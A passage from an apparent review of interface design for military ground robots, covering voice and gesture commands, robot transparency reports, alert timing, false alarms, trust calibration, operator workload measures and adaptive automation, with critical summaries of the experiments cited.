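| No line of sight | Works by radio | Fails | Works by radio |
| Jamming | Fails unless the robot can hear the soldier directly | Still works | Fails if the glove's signal can't reach the robot |

Microphones close to the mouth or against the throat reduce the effect of noise, but soldiers also shout when it is noisy. Shouting and whispering change the sound of words in different ways, and a recogniser that works well with normal speech may do badly with either. Accents add to the difficulty, and Ukrainian soldiers may mix Ukrainian and Russian in the same sentence. Translating every order into English first, as CommandSwarm does, makes it easier to support many languages but adds another stage that can fail.

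Fixed vocabularies work particularly badly under stress. A soldier who sees a drone diving at the robot is more likely to yell "get back!" than to begin with the call sign and the word "navigate". A language model might interpret the yell correctly, but it might also respond to a yell meant for another soldier. A push-to-talk button, which the SCOUT participants used, prevents most such accidents but occupies a hand. The robot should also check who is speaking, or an enemy within earshot could give it orders.

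A crew in a cellar several kilometres behind the robot has less use for speech and gesture. The robot's camera cannot see their gestures. They could point with a sensor glove, but pointing from the cellar doesn't identify a place near the robot without a map. They already have a screen in front of them, and tapping a map is quieter and more exact than speaking. Speech could still help a driver whose hands are busy with the controls, for example to switch cameras or mark a crater. Infantry walking beside a robot have more to gain from speech and gesture, provided the robot can follow them or find its way on its own.

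### When a second modality helps

Speech and gesture can back each other up or supply different parts of an order. *A Multi-Modal Intelligent User Interface for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Platforms* (Taylor, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2012) presents an interface that combines both with sketching, so that a user can draw what is hard to describe. The interface also asks clarifying questions and reports problems as the vehicle works.

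Using speech and gesture to back each other up works best for urgent orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot recognises a spoken "stop" and a stop gesture 80 per cent of the time each. If the soldier gives both and the robot obeys either, it stops 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), provided that the failures are independent. It will also stop by mistake more often, because an error in recognising either speech or gesture is enough, but for most supply robots an unnecessary stop is better than a missed one.

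For orders that could do serious harm if misunderstood, designers might require speech and gesture to agree. The robot would then accept a false order only if it misread both at once. But it would accept only 64 per cent of genuine orders (0.8 × 0.8), so soldiers would often have to repeat themselves.

If a soldier says "go behind that building" and points at the building, the robot needs both the speech and the gesture because each carries information that the other lacks. The chance of success is therefore again 64 per cent, unless the robot can fill the gap from its map or by asking. Pointing makes the order more precise but doesn't make recognition more reliable. It can also cause delay. When speech and gesture overlap, the interface by Barber and colleagues processes neither until both have finished.

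The 96 per cent figure depends on speech and gesture failing for different reasons. Speech still works when it is too dark for a camera to see gestures, and a gesture-sensing glove still works when gunfire drowns out speech. But a soldier under fire may be unable to use either method. He is lying down with his hands on his rifle, the noise covers his voice, and a wall may hide him from the robot. If his chance of getting through falls to 30 per cent by speech and 20 per cent by gesture, using both gives him only a 44 per cent chance, assuming he has time to try both. Jamming can also block both spoken orders and glove signals if they share a radio.

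A third input method helps only if it works in conditions where speech and gesture fail. A stop button on the soldier's chest or rifle works in noise and darkness, and he can find it by feel, but it still depends on the link to the robot. If jamming has cut that link, the robot does whatever the crew programmed it to do when it loses contact.

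## What should a robot report, and when?

On a map, a robot that has stopped because it lost contact can look the same as one stopped by a fallen tree. Suppose a supply robot is following waypoints at night, two kilometres ahead of the crew, when its icon stops moving. The operator could wait, take over the steering, send up a drone or treat the robot as lost.

To choose, he needs to know where the robot is, whether it can still move and how much battery it has left. He also needs to know why it stopped, since a fallen tree calls for a detour and an overheated motor may only need time to cool. He needs to know the likely outcome, such as whether another route would still get the food there before dawn, and how old the information is, because a report of a clear track may date from before the last shelling.

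All of this fits in a message of about 125 bytes, which even a poor link can usually carry: "Stopped 03:10 at point 6, tree across track. Detour adds 12 minutes, arrival 04:40. Detour last seen from the air yesterday."

The driver of a teleoperated robot makes the decisions, so he mainly needs to hear about faults he can't see on the video, such as a motor that has cut out. Reasons and predictions become important when software picks the route or the next action. The robots and planning programs in the experiments below did that in simulation, but few ground robots in combat do.

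### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information a robot should give its operator into three levels, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first helps the operator perceive the situation, the second helps them understand it, and the third helps them anticipate how it will change.

| Level | What the robot shows | Example of the stopped robot |
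|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | Stopped at point 6, battery at 60 per cent, still heading for the drop-off |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Tree across the track, mines reported in the field on the right |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, and how uncertain they are | Detour on the left should take 12 minutes, with a one-in-five chance of getting stuck |

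Transparency is how well the interface shows all this. The levels are independent, so a display could give an arrival time without explaining the route. No level covers the age of the information, though a position, a reason and a prediction can all be out of date.

Level 2 lets the operator correct the software. If he knows engineers cleared the field on the right this afternoon, he can tell the robot to ignore the mines. Without the explanation, he would see only that the robot was taking a strangely long route.

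### Does more information help?

The US Army Research Laboratory tested these levels on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and chooses its own actions. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the robot's icon move across a map and answered questions about it. A third saw only the state of its battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. Another third also saw zones of shelling, jamming and rough ground, which explained why those resources fell. The rest saw all of this plus the predicted resources at the end of the route and faded symbols for uncertain information.

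| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Correct answers to "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Workload as students rated it (out of 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

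The extra information made little difference to answers on the four questions used to compare all three groups. An overall test found a difference between the groups, but no two groups differed significantly on any single question. People who saw the reasons could say why the resources had fallen, but the researchers left that question out of the comparison because they considered it unfair to the group that had not seen them. Predictions brought no further gain in awareness, but nearly all the questions concerned the past or present, so the group that saw predictions had little chance to benefit from them. Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, and workload did not differ significantly.

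A later experiment with the same simulated robot gave people more to do. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, sixty participants looked for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. Each used four displays, which tested uncertainty separately from the other predictions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by Chen's group, reports that participants understood the robot's reasons and anticipated its next state better when the display added predictions to status and reasons. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not rise. The gain in understanding was modest, since the choice of display explained only about 6 per cent of the variation. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

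Reporting uncertainty proved more useful when people were choosing between plans. The US Defense Department's IMPACT project developed software that proposes plans for groups of air, ground and sea vehicles. In the first transparency study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues had students choose between two plans in each mission. The software's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Students made the best choices when they saw all three levels, and neither their response time nor their workload rose.

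When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, students again performed best with the most information, including uncertainty. This time they took significantly longer to respond, though their workload did not increase. Someone planning the defence of a base can probably wait a few more seconds, but a soldier whose robot is under attack may not be able to.

Surprisingly, telling operators how old information is can make their decisions worse. Wright and colleagues tested RoboLeader, a planning program that suggested route changes for a simulated convoy of robotic vehicles. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The 2018 review reports that in the first experiment, people who saw the reason without the age chose better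 routes and were less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

Chen's group suspects that the age of the information was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour earlier may have lifted or thickened, and participants couldn't tell which. The age of a video frame is much easier to use, because a four-second-old picture clearly doesn't show where a moving robot is now. For reports about the route, the software could explain what the age implies, for example "fog seen an hour ago, may have cleared, drone can check in five minutes". Wright and colleagues did not test a message like that. In their second experiment, participants already had information about both routes, and explanations didn't clearly help anyone and seemed to harm the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency.

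*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, another paper on the model by its developers, describes consistent results for task performance across the Autonomous Squad Member and IMPACT studies. The 2015 squad-member experiment fits that pattern less well, since adding predictions did not improve awareness. Explanations seem to help most when they bear directly on a decision the operator has to make.

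### On request, at intervals or on exceptions

Even a useful report can come at a bad time. A robot can report when the operator asks, at fixed intervals, or only when something unusual happens.

| Timing | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On request | The operator gets the report when he has time to read it | He has to suspect that something is wrong |
| At intervals | He knows when to expect news, so he may notice a missing report | Most reports contain nothing new, and an urgent one may have to wait |
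| On exceptions | He gets few interruptions | Silence can mean that all is well or that the robot can't report |

If a robot reports once a minute, the operator learns of an event an average of 30 seconds after it happens, which is enough time for the FPV drone in the earlier example to reach the robot. Reporting every ten seconds cuts the average delay to five seconds but produces 720 reports on a two-hour supply run. An operator who took two seconds to read each report would spend a fifth of the run reading them.

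Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, measured how often soldiers ask a robot for reports when they can choose. Twenty-nine officer candidates at Fort Benning sat at computers and moved automatically through a simulated city, clicking on armed enemies among the people they passed. A robot they never saw travelled a separate route by itself. The candidates could press a button to get a text count of the threats near the robot or a picture with boxes around the threats.

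The soldiers asked for a report every 12.4 seconds on average, but that doesn't mean soldiers in battle would want news that often. The robot had new information only every ten seconds, which probably kept some of them from asking more often. They also had to judge whether the robot's route was safe, and the rules counted it as unsafe after three unsafe reports in a row, so anyone who stopped asking could miss the third.

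How the number of requests changed is more informative than the average:

| People appearing per minute | 15 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports requested per stretch of route | 11.7 | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy in spotting threats | 91% | 97% | 88% |

Soldiers asked for significantly fewer reports at the busiest rate than at either of the slower ones. Barber and colleagues therefore advise against a strict rule, such as a fixed interval between reports, and suggest adjusting the timing to the soldier's task. But a robot can't easily tell how busy a soldier is, and he may most need a warning when he is too busy to ask for one. It seems safer to let him silence routine reports while still receiving urgent ones, such as news of a hit on the robot or a casualty's call for help.

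When a robot reports only exceptions, the operator also needs a way to tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that the robot or its link has failed. The robot can send a short "still working" signal every five seconds, which the control unit checks without notifying the operator. If the unit raises an alarm after 15 seconds without a signal, a robot moving at 10 km/h will have travelled about 42 metres since it last made contact. A shorter limit would cause more alarms during brief dropouts, just as a shorter limit on the timer that cuts a robot's motors would cause more stops.

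Soldiers also differed over the format of the reports. Seventeen mostly chose text and 12 mostly chose pictures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some who preferred text said it saved them from counting the threats themselves. Most soldiers chose a favourite early and kept to it, but 25 of the 29 used both formats at least once. A crew could therefore choose a default before a mission and switch to the other format with one tap. When the connection is poor, text is the better default, and the robot can send a picture when the operator doubts the count.

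### When the robot asks for help

In another part of the 2018 experiment, the robot decided when to interrupt the soldier. It sent 32 requests in about ten minutes, asking which route to take or which building to watch. Each request showed the scene from the robot's camera and from above, with the choices highlighted.

The researchers tried two designs for each kind of request. For routes, one design drew long arrows along each entire path, and the other drew short, bold arrows that showed only the direction. For buildings, one put coloured boxes round the choices, while the other also greyed out the surroundings and added detail to the aerial view.

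| | Routes, long arrows | Routes, short arrows | Buildings, boxes only | Buildings, surroundings greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 72% | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| Response time (differences not significant) | 5.1 s | 4.2 s | 4.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Workload (out of 100) | 16 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Usability as soldiers rated it (out of 100) | 78 | 80 | 78 | 81 |

The long arrows worked better because soldiers could see where each path led and what stood in the way. The arrows also raised workload slightly but significantly. Greying out the surroundings presumably removed clues that would have helped soldiers recognise the right building. Yet soldiers rated that design as significantly more usable, so their preference again did not match their performance.

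The report says the robot could not decide between "both options", which suggests that guessing would have been right about half the time. If so, only the long arrows brought soldiers clearly above chance. A robot that interrupts someone every 15 to 20 seconds for answers little better than chance would do better to follow a default rule. The simulation also paused whenever a request appeared, so these figures don't account for what a soldier might miss while answering. In battle, a soldier who takes five seconds to answer loses at least five seconds of attention to his surroundings.

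### Sight, sound and touch

A screen can show a map, a picture and a message that the operator can reread. Barber and colleagues cite a field study in which soldiers had better awareness with a visual display than with a spoken one, and found the information easier to recall. But a soldier has to look at a screen, while he can receive signals through other senses when his eyes are busy.

| Modality | Best use | Weakness in battle |
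|---|---|---|
| Screen | Maps, pictures, details he may need to check again | Takes his eyes off his surroundings and may give off light at night |
| Speech | Short explanations while his eyes are busy | Gunfire and radio traffic can drown it out, and he can't skim it |
| Vibration | Direction and urgency, delivered almost silently | Carries few distinct messages, and recoil or running may mask them |

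Reading the message about the fallen tree takes three or four seconds, and hearing it would take about ten. A control unit could instead vibrate to get the operator's attention, say "robot stopped, tree on track", and leave the details on the screen. Sound can also show direction. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Army experiment in which soldiers searched for targets through a robot's cameras. They responded faster and had a lower workload with head-controlled cameras and sounds that seemed to come from each target's position than with a helmet display and a joystick. The equipment was too bulky for infantry.

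Touch alone has had less testing. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared screens, a vibrating vest and both together. The 18 participants were students and researchers at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35. They monitored an autonomous car and an autonomous drone in simulation.

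In each trial, a sound warned of danger, and up to three other vehicles then closed in at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. They could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. The vest showed a vehicle's direction by vibrating at a matching point on the wearer's back. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the danger was above or below. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, said how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their awareness and workload. Everyone tried all six combinations three times.

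| | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, whether or not they also had screens, and the vest did not significantly change their workload. With every interface, monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to keep a supervisor aware of hazards.

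The study's method of scoring awareness weakens that conclusion. The score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how complex and changeable the situation seemed. With the vest alone, the screens were off, so participants could not see most of what was happening. For the drone, their awareness score was 5.5 points higher than with screens only, and about 3.3 of those points came from rating the situation as less demanding. The gain in understanding was significant for the vest and screens together, but not for the vest alone. The paper also doesn't report how often participants located the vehicles correctly, which would have shown whether they really were more aware.

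A battle would be a much harder test of the vest. A sound before each hazard alerted participants to pay attention, but a soldier usually gets no such warning. The simulator had the exact position of every vehicle, so the vest never gave a false alarm or missed a danger. A real robot would first have to detect the approaching drone or soldier with its own sensors. Participants had no other task, no time limit on their answers and no body armour over or under the vest. They were also rested, and the session lasted two hours at most.

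There is a better case for using touch in addition to screens. Wang and colleagues cite two analyses that pooled earlier experiments. In one, adding touch to other feedback improved performance, most of all when workload was high. In the other, vibration worked better than visual signals at prompting people in automated cars to take over when their eyes were busy. A vibration that means "look at the robot now" therefore seems a sensible first use of touch on the battlefield, since a soldier can learn one signal quickly and recognise it under stress.

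### False alarms and missed alarms

An alert is useful only if the operator responds to it sensibly. In an invented example, a robot's software examines 1,000 suspicious shapes on a track, ten of which are mines. A sensitive setting flags nine of the mines and about 50 harmless shapes. A stricter setting flags six of the mines and about five harmless shapes.

| Setting | Mines flagged | Mines missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
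|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | About 50 | 15% |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | About 5 | 55% |

Because mines are rare, more than five in six alerts from the sensitive detector are false, despite its apparent accuracy. After dozens of false alarms, the operator may start ignoring alerts or answering them slowly, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. With the strict setting, he has good reason to respond to an alert, but he still has to watch the video for mines the software misses, so it saves him little attention.

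Earlier research, as Barnes and colleagues summarise it, found that false alarms harmed overall performance more than missed alarms did. But in an experiment with RoboLeader, false alarms were less harmful to one task, searching for targets. Participants supervised simulated self-driving robots while searching the robots' video for targets. RoboLeader was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others, and the false-alarm group searched better.

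The likely explanation is that they could check an alert with a quick look at the map. People who couldn't rely on RoboLeader to warn them kept checking the map, so they knew more about what was on it but paid less attention to the video and searched less well. Barnes and his co-authors conclude that false alarms can be acceptable if they are easy to check and not too numerous. Each alert from the mine detector should therefore open a close-up of the suspicious shape. If the operator can dismiss it in two seconds, 50 false alarms take less than two minutes. If the robot has to stop for a minute each time, they add 50 minutes in the open.

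### Trusting a robot the right amount

Operators have calibrated trust when they rely on a robot as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Ignoring real alerts and constantly checking a reliable robot are both failures of calibration. More trust is not always better. In Wright's first experiment, people who saw either no reason or a reason with its age reported more trust in RoboLeader and chose worse routes than people who saw only the reason.

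Barnes and his co-authors describe another experiment in which trust did not match performance. People supervised a simulated robot that met pedestrians in its path. Its software picked a response under the rules of engagement and was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. In some runs the person was in the loop and had to approve each response, while in others the person was on the loop and could only veto it. Overall, people made the safest decisions on the loop, where they corrected many of the unreliable software's mistakes and mostly left the reliable software alone. In the loop, they too often overruled software that was right. Yet they said they trusted being in the loop more than a fully autonomous robot, even though the autonomous robot did better than they did when its software was reliable.

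These results are also the best available evidence on whether soldiers abandon autonomy they find unreliable. In them, people ignored alerts after false alarms and overruled software when it asked for approval. Boyce and colleagues argue that soldiers who don't trust a robot may see it as extra work with no benefit. None of this shows soldiers in the field switching off a robot's autonomy, but they plausibly would, because they can fall back on manual control and they suffer the consequences of the software's mistakes.

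Sometimes the operator would be right to switch the autonomy off. In the earlier waypoint-driving example, it saved him a little over seven and a half minutes of attention per kilometre compared with steering by hand. If the robot needs 15 minutes of his attention each time it gets stuck, the autonomy saves attention overall only if this happens less than about once every two kilometres. The robot may easily get stuck less often than that on smooth tracks, but it may not on shelled ground.

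The operator can judge when to trust the robot only if he knows how it performs in each kind of terrain. Boyce and colleagues list advice from Lee and See, two specialists in trust in automation, who want designers to display a system's past performance and teach people its limits. Suppose a robot drove without help on 38 of 40 runs along the usual track, but on only 11 of 20 through tall grass. Its overall success rate is 82 per cent, and an operator who saw only that figure would trust the robot too little on the track and too much in the grass.

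## How is operator burden measured and reduced?

An operator uses up attention checking on a robot he doesn't fully trust, and neither he nor his commander can easily tell how much he has left. Researchers estimate this by asking him, giving him a second task, testing what he knows about the situation, or recording signals from his body. Any of these methods can fail to detect that an operator is close to overload.

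### The questionnaire

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers often just average the six ratings, as *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) did with 21-point scales. In the original version, people also say which scales matter most for the task, and researchers weight the ratings accordingly.

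An average workload score can hide high ratings on individual scales. If a driver rates mental demand and time pressure at 90 out of 100 and the other four scales at 15, his score is 40. A soldier loading crates at a steady pace could rate every scale at 40 and get the same score, but he is much less likely to miss a radio call. Autonomy may also reduce mental demand and effort without reducing time pressure, as the same paper suggests for people directing a swarm. Even if a ground robot steers itself, its operator may still have little time to react to drones hunting it.

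People usually fill in the index after the task, so a desperate minute can disappear into an hour of easy driving.

### Why good driving proves little

To find the limit of an operator's capacity before a crisis, researchers measure how well he handles a secondary task alongside the main one. The driver in the earlier example steers equally well on a dry track and in deep ruts, but suppose steering takes 60 per cent of his capacity on the track and 90 per cent in the ruts. He can easily handle a radio question that takes another 20 per cent on the track, but in the ruts it brings the total to 110 per cent, so he will either ignore the question or answer it and hit a crater.

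Measuring only an operator's main task can miss a change in burden. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated aerial drone and a ground robot that followed waypoints by itself, while also answering radio calls and watching a map for icons that moved. In some missions, software identified the drone's targets for them. The software had no significant effect on how they dealt with the ground robot's stops, but they noticed 50 per cent of the moved icons with its help and only 23 per cent without it.

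A secondary task adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and a busy operator may drop it. In the field, a crew could instead time replies to the radio calls it already has to answer. A driver who normally replies in three seconds and now takes ten is probably running out of capacity, even if the robot is still on the track.

Situation-awareness questions test what the operator knows. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) paused a simulation, blanked the screen so that people couldn't look up the answers, and had them write down their responses. This method can't be used during a real battle. Parasuraman and his co-authors put yes-or-no questions into the radio traffic while the mission continued. Without automation, people got only 30 per cent right, worse than guessing, so many answers were probably late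 or missing. A low score on such questions can therefore mean that the operator didn't know the answer or had no time to reply.

### Signals from the body

Sensors can monitor an operator's burden continuously without interrupting him. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combined the NASA index with blink rate, facial temperature and the skin's electrical response, which changes with sweating.

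Pupil size, blinking and heart rate are hard to interpret as measures of workload. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, people's pupils were largest when they worked without automation, which was also when they rated their workload highest. But within each condition, people with larger pupils did not report a higher workload than the others. Pupil size may therefore show that one operator's workload has changed, but it can't show which of two operators is busier. These signals also change for reasons other than workload. Pupils react to light, blinking can increase with fatigue as well as with workload, and a soldier's heart rate rises when he runs, carries a load or is afraid.

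Software can combine several signals to estimate workload, but it must first be trained on examples with known workloads. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) took these from a computer model of how demanding each task should be. Software trained this way can match the model closely and still misjudge someone who finds the task unusually hard. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) estimates only the load from speaking and reports that its method works across different people and tasks. That could help with a crew that is always on the radio, but a driver can be overloaded without speaking.

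| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | How demanding the task felt | Short peaks, and demands people forget or play down |
| Secondary task | Spare capacity | The load of the main task alone, since the second task adds to it |
| Situation-awareness questions | What the operator knows at that moment | Why he doesn't know something |
| Body signals | Changes from minute to minute | Whether work, fear, fatigue or exertion caused them |

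### Spreading work across the senses

Operator burden depends on which tasks are combined as well as on the total amount of work, because some tasks interfere with each other more than others. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory explains this by dividing mental capacity into partly separate pools. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and responding by hand and by voice. Two tasks should interfere less if they draw on different pools.

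Steering a robot by video takes the eyes, spatial thinking and the hands. The theory makes these predictions about adding a second task:

| Added task | What it shares with steering | Expected interference |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging a waypoint on a map | Eyes, spatial thinking, hands | High |
| Reading a text message | Eyes | Medium |
| Working out where a sound came from | Spatial thinking | Medium |
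| Answering a radio question aloud | Little | Low |

Field experiments with soldiers at Fort Benning partly support these predictions. Barnes and colleagues report that soldiers who drove a small teleoperated robot by hand while controlling its arm by voice needed less time and effort when doing several tasks at once. Voice control worked poorly for the arm's pan and tilt, which, like steering, require continuous movement.

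Han, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, tested the theory more directly. Eleven people, eight of them first responders, teleoperated a small robot through an indoor course of about 92 square metres, looking for four hidden threats. A simulated sensor indicated the direction of the nearest threat with either a line on the screen or a pinging sound in their headphones. About every 30 seconds, they also received a sequence of five directions, such as "up" or "left", as either text or speech, to remember and enter on the game controller.

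Each person tried all four combinations. Han and his colleagues expected lower workload and better performance when the two kinds of information used different senses. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, and people took about eight minutes to clear the course with every combination. An overall test suggested that accuracy on the memory task differed among the combinations, but no two combinations differed significantly.

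With only 11 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also doesn't fit the theory very well. Han and his colleagues counted using sound for both the threat signal and the memory task as putting everything in one channel. But drivers steered by sight, so this combination kept both extra tasks away from their busiest sense. The memory task was verbal, but its words described directions, which may have interfered with steering in every combination.

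Participants also differed. Three usually did the memory task faster when they heard it, and one usually did better when he read it. One person stopped responding to the memory task when everything was on the screen, possibly because he was overloaded. Han and colleagues conclude that sound may be more useful for occasional alerts than for a steady flow of information. They cite an experiment in which army platoon leaders reacted fastest to alerts they heard and slowest to alerts they saw.

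### Does automation free attention?

Unlike moving work to another sense, automation can take some of it away from the operator. In the first of the Army-sponsored experiments on autonomy and safety that Barnes and his co-authors reviewed, people supervised model robots in a 1:35 scale model of an Iraqi city. A person or the automation had to notice a possibly important object and stop the robot, identify the object, and then choose a response under the rules of engagement.

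| | Manual | Shared | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the object and stopping | Person | Software | Software |
| Identifying it | Person | Person | Software, with human override |
| Choosing a response | Person | Software | Software, with human override |
| Accuracy in noticing and stopping | 37% | 58% | 67% |

A person controlling the robot manually missed nearly two-thirds of the objects, so even mediocre software made the robot safer for people near it. Dividing the work between the operator and the software gave the best results for identifying objects and choosing responses, except when the operator's workload was high. Overriding the software sometimes worsened the results. This also happened in the follow-up experiment described in the previous section, when people had to approve every decision.

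This experiment shows that software can notice things an operator misses, but it doesn't show that the operator used his freed attention to look around, because the software took over the looking. Wright and her colleagues separately tested whether operators use freed attention this way. Thirty civilians each acted as the commander of a crewed vehicle in a simulated convoy with a ground robot and a drone. The vehicles followed planned routes by themselves. The commander had to keep them the right distance apart by pausing and restarting them, change the route when it was blocked or dangerous, and watch without help for armed people and vehicles around his own vehicle.

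In one condition, the planning program RoboLeader kept the distances. In another, it also proposed new routes for him to approve.

| | No help | Help with distances | Help with distances and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Correct answers to awareness questions (differences not significant) | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| NASA Task Load Index (out of 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

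When RoboLeader kept the distances, operators looked at the camera views more and found about one more threat in every ten. When it also planned the routes, their workload fell again, but they didn't find any more threats. Keeping the distances had probably interrupted them constantly, while route changes came up only a few times per mission, so automating the routes freed less of their attention. Even with RoboLeader's help, operators missed over a third of the threats.

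People who did well on a test of spatial orientation found the most threats when RoboLeader only kept the distances, and did worse when it also planned routes. Those who did poorly on the test improved with each increase in automation. An army therefore shouldn't assume that the same amount of automation suits every operator, or that an operator with a lower workload score is watching for threats. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports an even larger drop in workload score, from 61.7 to 32.9, when ten people switched from teleoperating a drilling robot to supervising a semi-autonomous one. This result is encouraging for drilling, but a soldier would also need to notice what was happening behind him.

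### Help that comes and goes

Adaptive automation gives the operator more help when he is busy and less when he isn't. The US Army's human-robot interface programme had this goal in 2005, when Tierney and colleagues described plans to take tasks from a soldier or give them back at the right time. The software has to estimate the soldier's workload, choose a task to automate or a message to present differently, make the change, and later undo it.

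Adaptive automation can change how much the robot does by itself based on events (such as a drone warning), the operator's performance or body signals, a model of the task, or a mixture of these. *Adaptive Automation Effects On Operator Performance During A Reconnaissance Mission* simulated a ground robot that switched between teleoperation and semi-autonomy depending on how much the operator had to do.

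The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is weaker evidence for adaptive help than it first appears. People noticed 58 per cent of the moved icons with adaptive help, compared with 43 per cent with fixed help, and rated their workload at 24 instead of 33 out of 100. However, the fixed help came on halfway through every five-minute mission, and the adaptive help came on at the same moment, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes so far. That happened in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so in those 60 the two versions were identical. The other four could have raised the average by at most about six percentage points, so most of the 15-point gap must have another cause.

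Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, built a system that could also withdraw its help. They tested it with 18 people, seven of them robotics students. The tasks came from a NASA simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft: keeping a moving circle on target, resetting alarms, managing fuel and answering radio calls. Participants had to walk between separate screens for each task. Their workload switched between underload, normal load and overload across seven 7.5-minute periods, with one alarm a minute during underload and twenty during overload.

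The system worked as follows:

1. Estimate workload. A chest sensor and a microphone recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, neural networks used the last 30 seconds of data to estimate separate parts of the workload, including thinking, speaking and physical effort. Another network predicted performance a minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a change. If predicted performance fell below 0.70, or three estimates in a row showed overload, the system selected the tasks the person wasn't working on. It could also choose a different modality for an alert or a reply.
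3. Act. The system took over the selected tasks and marked them with a green icon. It could delay a sound by five seconds if the person was speaking or listening, and let him answer radio calls by voice instead of with a mouse.
4. Hand the tasks back. This happened when predicted performance rose above 0.85 or three estimates in a row showed underload.

Ten people worked without the system. The other eight each tried two versions, one that both automated tasks and changed modalities, and another that did only one of these.

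| | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated workload without the system (out of 62) | 9.8 | 28.7 | 44.0 |
| Estimated workload with it | 10.6 | 27.1 | 39.8 |
| People's own ratings without it (6 to 30) | 8.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| People's own ratings with it | 9.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Alarms reset in time without it | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Alarms reset in time, automating tasks only | 100% | 94% | 85% |
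| Alarms reset in time, changing modalities only | 92% | 99% | 76% |
| Alarms reset in time, both | 100% | 95% | 75% |

During overload, people with the system rated their workload significantly lower than people without it. But the two groups' scores on the NASA Task Load Index, completed at the end, were almost identical, at 60.0 and 60.2. A single rating of nearly an hour's work evidently obscured the difference found in ratings during the trial.

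Changing modalities helped about as much as automating tasks, probably because people could answer the radio without walking to another screen. But the voice-control software only detected that someone was speaking and assumed they had named the right radio and frequency, so the trial left out the recognition errors that make voice control difficult in battle. Only four people tried each single-change version, and Heard and colleagues rightly call the trial a pilot study. Combining both changes wasn't always best. During overload, people kept the fuel at the right level 61 per cent of the time with both changes, compared with 68 per cent without the system.

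### Switching, surprise and boredom

Adaptive automation can become unstable. Suppose the software takes over the robot's camera because the driver is overloaded in deep ruts. His workload drops, which triggers the software to give the camera back while the ruts are as deep as before. He is overloaded again within seconds, and each change forces him to work out who is controlling what.

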